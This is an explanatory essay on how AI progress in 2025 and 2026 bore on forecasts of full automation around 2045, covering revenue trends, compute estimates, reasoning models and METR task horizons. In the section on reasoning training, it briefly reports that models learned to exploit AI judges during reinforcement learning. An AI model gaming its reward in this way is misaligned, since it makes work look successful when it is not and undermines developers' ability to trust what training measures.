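# How AI progress in 2025 and 2026 bore on forecasts of full automation around 2045

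## What did the 2045 forecasts claim, and why?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or use. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many dates and report the median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In early 2025, forecasts varied widely. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century.

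Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's forecasts fell in between. Both had worked on forecasting at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and were launching Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that a person can do through a computer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show, he gave the date as "around 2045", and Besiroglu said his own timeline was roughly five years, or 20%, shorter. Among people who work on AI, 2045 was late enough to need defending, though it would sound soon to most people.

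### The milestones in order

Forecasters disagree partly because they are dating different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for short timelines, mostly dates events inside AI companies. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes in terms of a company's choice between its programmers and its AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published forecasts for two later milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. For the far end of the scale, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics.

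| Milestone | What it means | Who forecasts it, and for when |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project: median mid-2028 (spring 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
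| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work | Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Full automation of remote work | AI does every job that a person can do through a computer | Erdil: median about 2045; Besiroglu: about 2040 (both April 2025) |
| Full automation of labour | AI and robots do all paid work, physical work included | Academics surveyed in 2023: median 2116 for all occupations becoming automatable |

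A forecast of an Automated Coder in 2027 is compatible with a forecast of full remote-work automation in 2045, because an AI company could stop needing programmers while most accountants, recruiters and project managers kept their jobs for years. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is also logically compatible with the 2045 forecast, but Erdil's reasons for expecting 2045 count against one arriving that early.

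The third milestone is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which AI Futures Project specifies as a system that could fully automate 95% of US remote jobs if it had the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips. This milestone is about ability, whereas Erdil's revenue argument is about use. A forecast of the ability in 2027 and a forecast of complete use in 2045 can therefore both be right, but only if deployment takes most of two decades or the last few per cent of jobs remain unautomated for that long. Erdil does not expect such a delay. On the podcast he was answering a question about when a "drop-in" replacement for a remote worker would exist, so the two camps do disagree on this milestone.

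The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. The academics in the 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming automatable, even though the first seems to imply the second.

### From Nvidia's revenue to 2045

Erdil first argues that people who expect full automation within a few years are extending a trend but rarely say which one. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. The share of US income that goes to workers is measurable, but extending that trend puts full automation a century or more away. People seem to be extrapolating from how impressive AI systems feel, and nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs.

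He prefers revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and its customers include both the large technology companies and the AI laboratories.

Erdil projects the trend in AI revenue to the point where it equals the world's wage bill for remote work, reasoning that AI would then roughly be doing that work. To estimate the wage bill, he takes labour's share of US output as about 60% and cites a 2020 estimate by Dingel and Neiman that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, which gives about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get about $30 trillion, then lowers the figure to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

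Erdil puts spending on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 at about $100 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would require a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. If spending kept doubling about once a year, that would take seven to eight years.

Erdil does not expect Nvidia's revenue to keep growing at a constant percentage rate. Since early 2023, its annualised revenue (a quarter's sales scaled up to a year) had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace full automation would take centuries. He also points to the internet industry, whose worldwide revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. His forecast falls between linear growth and growth at a constant percentage rate. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles,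 while Erdil assumes it falls by about 30%.

The effect of that 30% on the result can be calculated. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, each doubling lasts *q* = 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before it, and *n* doublings take (*q*ⁿ − 1)/(*q* − 1) times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes one year, the totals are as follows.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings | Years for eight doublings |
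|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 26 | 38 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 127 | 255 |

These calculations use round numbers and do not reproduce Erdil's own curve. A 30% fall per doubling gives 20 years only if the first doubling takes six to nine months. A 10% fall per doubling gives about one decade. This suggests that Erdil's claim is too strong when he writes that any allowance for a slowdown would give timelines of several decades, so that the exact figure matters for the date but not for the conclusion. The forecast depends heavily on how quickly growth slows, which two years of Nvidia's accounts could not establish.

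Erdil still gives about a 30% chance that remote work will be fully automated within ten years, which is roughly what would happen if revenue growth did not slow at all.

### Why he did not expect software to close the gap

Most forecasts of full automation within a few years depend on progress speeding up, usually through a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI becomes good enough at research to improve its own software, the better software produces more and smarter AI researchers, and progress accelerates rapidly with little growth in computing hardware.

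Erdil has three objections. First, a researcher's job is messy and involves much besides writing code and reasoning about results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Second, research also requires data and computing power for experiments, so adding researchers without adding chips would soon lead to shortages of both. Third, forecasters tend to measure software progress as if it cut the cost of training or running every system by the same factor. Erdil thinks that most important innovations work only at large scale, so software progress could stall if hardware progress did.

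Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* quantifies the second objection. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, adding more of one input helps less and less unless the other grows too. A 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, the acceleration would die out before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, as the essay acknowledges, and manufacturing is a distant comparison.

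In the Patel interview, Besiroglu offered more direct evidence that research needs hardware. In traditional software, algorithms have improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware. In AI, algorithms began improving faster when the computing power used for training began growing faster. Important innovations come mostly from laboratories with many chips, and several, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, were ways to use chips more fully. As Patel objected, these are only correlations. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. He also cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers guessed that with one-thirtieth of their computing power they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil replied that researchers who imagine losing their own chips would still benefit from everyone else's experiments,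 and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses chips. Besiroglu admitted that the data were poor on both sides.

That may be why Erdil calls his own arguments "not very strong". If those arguments are wrong, he thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. Overall, he gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles.

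He and Besiroglu instead expect broad automation, in which AI changes the world by spreading through the whole economy. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the growth of cities. On this view, AI can eventually bring explosive growth because its earnings pay for more chips, power stations and data. But this feedback requires an economy that AI has already largely automated, so it cannot make that automation happen much sooner.

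### Moravec's paradox and the cost of a digital worker

Erdil's third argument concerns what AI workers will cost. It starts from an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at perception and movement. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined seeing and walking for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

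Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used this to predict a rough order of automation. He expected software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and research, much digital art and parts of senior management to be automated early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated late. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if the best people are far better than the median person at a skill, evolution has probably not optimised it and machines should master it sooner.

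The 2025 essay uses the paradox to argue that AI's advantage over people in speed and cost should keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks that suit human brains better. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs like those done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, were already using far more computation per answer.

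*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the website normaltech.ai, disputes the premise, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks that remain inevitably suggest that what is easy for one is hard for the other. Computer vision was a stock example of a hard problem until deep learning largely solved object recognition around 2012. The criticism weakens any forecast that agency or dexterity must come late because evolution worked on it for longer. It has less bearing on the claim about cost, since anyone can measure an agent's cost per finished job without a theory of evolution.

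Erdil then checks his date separately by estimating when the world's chips will do as much computation as the world's brains. This is reasoning from first principles, including the resources that the human brain uses, which he had contrasted with extrapolation from past abilities in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025).

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. If the price of computation keeps falling as it has, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Suppose the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data centres:

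3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 10¹³ dollars per year = 3 × 10³³ FLOP per year

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is 10²⁶ FLOP per second. Erdil estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the brains of some eight billion people perform a little under 10²⁵. The chips would have about ten times as much computing power as all those brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to four million brains.

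This is only loose support for a date in the 2040s. Erdil's 2024 essay allows anything from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a brain, so the ratio in 20 years could be anywhere from about one to about a hundred. The comparison also covers all human brains, although the milestone concerns only remote work. Counting only remote workers would bring the crossing forward by years. But the crossing could also come later, because the assumed $10 trillion a year is close to a tenth of current world output, and Erdil himself calls it generous.

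He also uses revenue to argue that AI was not yet producing much more value per unit of computation than people do. The industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year from chips equivalent to a few million H100s, the standard Nvidia data-centre chip of the time, or about $10,000 a year per chip. An H100 has about the raw processing power of a human brain, and the average person in the world produces about $10,000 a year. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, despite much better models, so all the growth in revenue had come from adding chips.

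Epoch AI also built a full economic model, *GATE* (2025), on similar foundations. In the model, growing computing power automates more and more tasks, and part of the resulting output is reinvested in AI. Even under conservative assumptions, it projects enough computing power within two decades to automate most tasks. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* with median settings gives 2034 for human-level AI, well before Erdil's date.

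### How many abilities are missing?

Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion by comparing growth in computing power with the number of abilities AI had gained. Over about ten years, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. In that time AI had gained perhaps three major abilities, or about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including mathematics and code. He thought it might still lack coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act independently, and a human-like grasp of images and sound together with text. He also thought computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate, that growth would add about one more ability.

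Patel replied that reasoning had turned out to be easy to add. It took a small amount of extra training on top of a model already trained on internet text, and acting independently might be just as easy to add. Besiroglu thought reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, since it relied on tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of training text that nobody had in 2015. Neither can show that the next ability will develop as reasoning did, and the comparison also depends heavily on how one divides up abilities.

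Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague, drew a more hopeful conclusion from much the same evidence. On an Epoch AI podcast in the first half of 2025, the two mainly discussed when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett expected growth of 30% a year to take 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that machines as good as people at everything would produce it.

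Barnett and Erdil agreed on much, including Moravec's paradox and the greater importance of ordinary work than scientific genius. Barnett was more impressed by how quickly models had improved on tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone within a year from little better than guessing to beating the graduate students who set the human baseline. He argued that perhaps three or four kinds of ability remained, which would take 10 to 15 years at the pace of the previous decade. Erdil replied that computing power had grown about a billionfold in that decade and could not do so again in the next, and Barnett agreed.

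Barnett thought the main gap was memory, because models lost track of a conversation after a few hours and most jobs need months of context. Erdil thought models also lacked another skill, which he illustrated with a puzzle. A model must find a password in one of several numbered files, and is penalized for each file it opens. It learns that whenever a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too, so the password must be in the last file. Reasoning models that could solve hard mathematics problems still opened files at random. The puzzle is short, so memory cannot explain the failure. Erdil admitted that developers could fix any one puzzle of this kind, but he saw no steady trend in the underlying skill from which he could project a date.

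The conversation also shows how imprecise these medians are. Erdil gave 30 years for AI that could do any remote job, down from 40 in November 2023, but in his April essay he gave 20 for nearly the same milestone. He had shortened his dates mainly because the leading laboratories' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Despite these long medians, he gave about a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030.

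### The rival view, and what would decide between them

Three weeks before Erdil's essay, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario built on the mechanism that Erdil doubts. AI takes over coding, then the choice and interpretation of experiments. Each gain speeds up the next until AI far exceeds human experts, and automation of the rest of the economy follows. On this view, nobody needs to automate an office manager's work first, because the automated researchers will find out how to do it. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, which many readers missed. They have changed their dates more than once since.

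Erdil's forecast is hard to refute with 20 months of evidence, because his median is 20 years away and he also gave 30% to the first decade. His reasons are easier to test than his date, and revenue is the clearest example. He wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. Besiroglu said that revenue of $100 billion a year at OpenAI would not change his view much, but $500 billion would. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that fourfold revenue growth in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and twofold growth or less to longer ones. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were considering revenue as a basis for their own model, so the two camps now track some of the same numbers.

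The cost of agents is relevant to the comparison with brains. Erdil expected no dramatic rise in revenue per chip before wide automation, and would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030. If agents instead took on longer jobs at falling prices, and each chip generated several times $10,000 a year in revenue, AI could replace remote workers with far fewer chips than he assumed.

He set a demanding threshold for the speed of AI research, a tenfold acceleration with little new hardware. A doubling would fall well short of that, but it would still count against his view that experiments limit the speed of research, particularly if it came from AI doing the work rather than from more chips.

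Erdil predicted in 2024 that software engineering would be among the first jobs to be automated, so progress in coding is weaker evidence against the 2045 forecasts than it might seem. The two sides disagree about everything else. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released video game that it had never read about and play it through to the end. Erdil said that competence at Pokémon games for which the model knows no walkthrough would change his mind more than revenue growth would.

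## What did reasoning models change, and at what cost?

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, seven months before Erdil published his forecast in April 2025. By then, forecasters with short timelines were already citing them as a new way to turn computing power into ability. Erdil pointed out that they needed far more computation for every answer, and he expected agents to become slower and more expensive as their tasks grew more demanding.

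### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. To make a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a program can check. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model writes several attempts at answering a question, and a program called a verifier scores each attempt 1 if correct and 0 if not. The developers then adjust the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the incorrect ones less likely, and repeat the process with another question.

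The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics problems, the model had to write its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the right one. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. It avoided using a second AI model as the judge because it had seen that models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. Neither reward depended on length, but the model's responses grew longer during training because longer reasoning led to more correct answers.

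Verifiers are inexpensive to run and always give the same answer the same score. They are also hard to game, provided that they check what the developer wants, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. But the method needs tasks with checkable results, and much of what people want from an assistant has none. Mathematics and code were therefore the obvious places to start.

The extra length costs money because each token, a word or fragment of a word, takes computation to produce. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Together, these increases make an answer 20 to 60 times as long. A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it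 pays for this inference compute with every question.

### How much faster did progress become?

No single test can follow AI progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

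expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the models' benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI sets the index's scale arbitrarily, by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

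Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year among earlier models. The record rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the older trend had continued, the record would have been about 144.

Index points are easier to interpret as changes in the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. When the index was new, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. If that still holds, the length doubles every ten months at 6 points a year and about every four months at 14 points a year.

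Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier scores and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

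On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, with no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not targeted such conditions, and adds that a change would be hard to detect with only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. If the training focus explains the result, it also limits what the other three measures can show, since they draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers were training for.

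The date of the break is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and estimated a 90% acceleration. Developers were changing several things around then, including how much reinforcement learning they did and how long they let models think, and the index cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the difference between its two trend lines partly reflects release date rather than method. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise the index more than general ability.

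AI progress on checkable technical work clearly sped up, by a factor of about two. It is much less certain how much progress on other work sped up, and automating all remote work requires progress there too.

### Better thinking or just more of it?

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recalled the excitement at the start of 2025. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as being "now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The excitement had a sound technical basis, because reinforcement learning had so far used little computing power compared with the original training on text. Companies could therefore increase that computing power tenfold or even a hundredfold before doubling the total cost of training a model.

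That easy growth was limited. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI. Computing power for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it could catch up with the total used to train leading models within about a year, and its growth would then slow to around fourfold a year. The index shows no clear slowdown so far. Its trend continued in a straight line to June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but the best of them came close enough to fall within the range Epoch AI expected.

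A more serious worry was that much of the improvement came from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do than the older one if it wrote no more. He attributed that part of the gain to better training and the rest to longer thinking.

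| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, both now old. The division is also a little artificial, because the training taught the model to use long chains of reasoning. Still, longer thinking costs money every time the model is used. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that developers could go from no thinking time to a minute, but that the world did not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. He concluded that much of the gain had been a one-off.

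Ord thought more reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for longer thinking as a source of progress. He estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating that estimate with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, Ord was reading slopes from a few points, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper.

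Ord then estimated what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Using a METR chart of performance against spending, he divided the spending each model needed by the length of task it could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as METR's human software engineers. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could do. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and perhaps several times too high. If the pattern held, though, AI would be able to do tasks of each new length well before anyone could afford to use it for them. That would fit Erdil's view that AI's cost advantage shrinks as its work gets closer to what people do.

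### Cost per answer and cost per worker

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, noted in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the cost of running a model can rise because the model uses more compute on the same job or because it is doing bigger jobs. Bigger jobs also cost more when people do them.

Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour. The figures for the AI models here are invented.

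| | Time a person would take | Cost of the person | Cost of the AI | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 minutes | $20 | $0.60 | 3% |
| Newer model, bigger task | 10 hours | $1,200 | $36 | 3% |
| Newer model, bigger task and much more thinking | 10 hours | $1,200 | $360 | 30% |

The cost of an answer rises sixtyfold between the first two rows, but the AI is still just as good a bargain. Progress of that kind can continue as long as models keep improving. In the third row, the model has lost much of its price advantage, and another tenfold increase in cost would make it more expensive than the engineer.

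Redwood's essay illustrated the point with made-up data, but a later Redwood analysis used METR's results. It estimated the cost of the tasks each model had completed near the limit of its ability, using the number of tokens and their market price. The typical cost was around 3% of what a person would charge, and that share did not rise as the tasks grew from minutes to hours. Limiting each model's budget to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in task length.

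The two analyses of METR data differ mainly in which cost they divide by which task length. A model's time horizon comes from a curve fitted to its results on all tasks, so successes on very long tasks help raise it. Ord's method takes a budget large enough to cover those long tasks and divides it by the horizon, which is shorter. In Redwood's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, whereas Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Redwood's approach is the better guide to what a company would pay for finished work.

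It persuaded Wiblin, who withdrew much of his January argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July. He no longer expected inference costs to hold AI back much in the next few years. He added that if an AI cost 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think 30 times longer on an important job and still pay no more than it would for a person. That would bring a one-off, possibly small gain and use up the whole saving.

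The 3% figure comes from one benchmark, and it could be too low for several reasons. It counts only successful attempts, which are probably cheaper, and leaves out the wages of whoever checks the work. The people METR timed were also new to the code. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time, and for those tasks 3% would become 30%. The lack of an upward trend is more reliable than the figure itself, since most of these errors would affect old and new models alike.

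The cost of a given level of ability also falls after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year for AI in general, though it suspects that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

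Erdil's prediction therefore did badly on software tasks. Agents used far more computation, as he expected, but they also did far more work, and their price advantage over people did not visibly shrink. His broader claim was that costs would rise as AI moved on to work that involves images, long memory and many separate actions, but METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming. Nobody has produced a comparable series for other kinds of work, such as an office manager's.

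He could also turn out to be right because of a chip shortage. Wiblin reported that the rent for an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, had risen 50% since December 2025, whereas the price of computation had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the best models, especially for agents that must keep a lot of text in memory. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Erdil had estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 matched only four million human brains. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on memory and the second on arithmetic. Still, if an agent could do roughly one person's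 work, a lack of chips would be a weak reason to expect remote workers to keep their jobs into the 2040s.

### The mathematics of 2026

Reasoning models have gone furthest in mathematics. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was general-purpose and used no mathematical software. Wiblin described how it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded.

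Mathematicians gave three reasons why no person had found the proof first. Most experts believed the conjecture, so they spent little time trying to disprove it. The proof borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. It was also so laborious that one mathematician who had tried the same approach gave up. All three obstacles favor a machine that has read almost everything and does not get bored, but overcoming them does not require unusual insight.

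Wiblin said in July the result had not moved his timelines. He already assumed AI would become superhuman at mathematics, since developers train for it and programs can check the answers. OpenAI had also not disclosed how many other problems it had tried, or how much computation it had used. He would have been more impressed by flashes of insight in a model's reasoning, because nobody rewards models for those directly and the same ability might carry over to economics, chemistry or AI research. He was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics by then.

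If many experts have long tried to solve a problem, it did not stay unsolved through neglect, so an AI solution to it is stronger evidence that AI can do mathematics that people cannot. A very long proof is also relevant to Besiroglu's doubt about whether models can stay coherent over long tasks, but only for work in which a program catches each mistake.

Mathematics suits this kind of training better than almost any other work because a proof checker is close to a perfect verifier, so success in mathematics is hard to use as evidence about the 2045 forecast. Erdil had also expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics early, so the unit distance result fits the order of events he predicted. AI would give stronger evidence of general ability by succeeding at work that has no verifier and that developers had not trained it for, such as running a business at a profit or mastering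 an unfamiliar video game. Mathematics also needs no laboratory or data from the outside world, so a proof does not test Erdil's claim that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back automated AI research.

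## What do longer agent tasks say about whole jobs?

Besiroglu thought in 2025 that AI might still be unable to stay coherent over very long tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the most direct evidence on that ability. Forecasters with short timelines rely on it heavily. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

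### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which one very slow tester distorts less than an ordinary average. If no tester has finished a task, METR uses an expert's estimate.

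Each model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance *p* that the model completes a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. The predicted chance of success is 56% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on forty-hour ones.

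The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works. When an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours, it is typically several times faster. Repeating a task doesn't count as doing a longer one. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

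### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
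| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Every row except the last is from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.5 is about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reported results for newer public models on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the record task length doubled three times in the year after Opus 4.5.

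When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the record horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most people now quote a doubling time of about four months. That figure is shorter partly because it covers a more recent period. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019 onwards but 165 days from 2023 onwards.

The other was the set of tasks, which METR (2026) enlarged that January from 170 to 228, adding 73, dropping 15 and revising 53. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell to 131 days, and since 2024 it was 89 days. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the suite an improvement overall.

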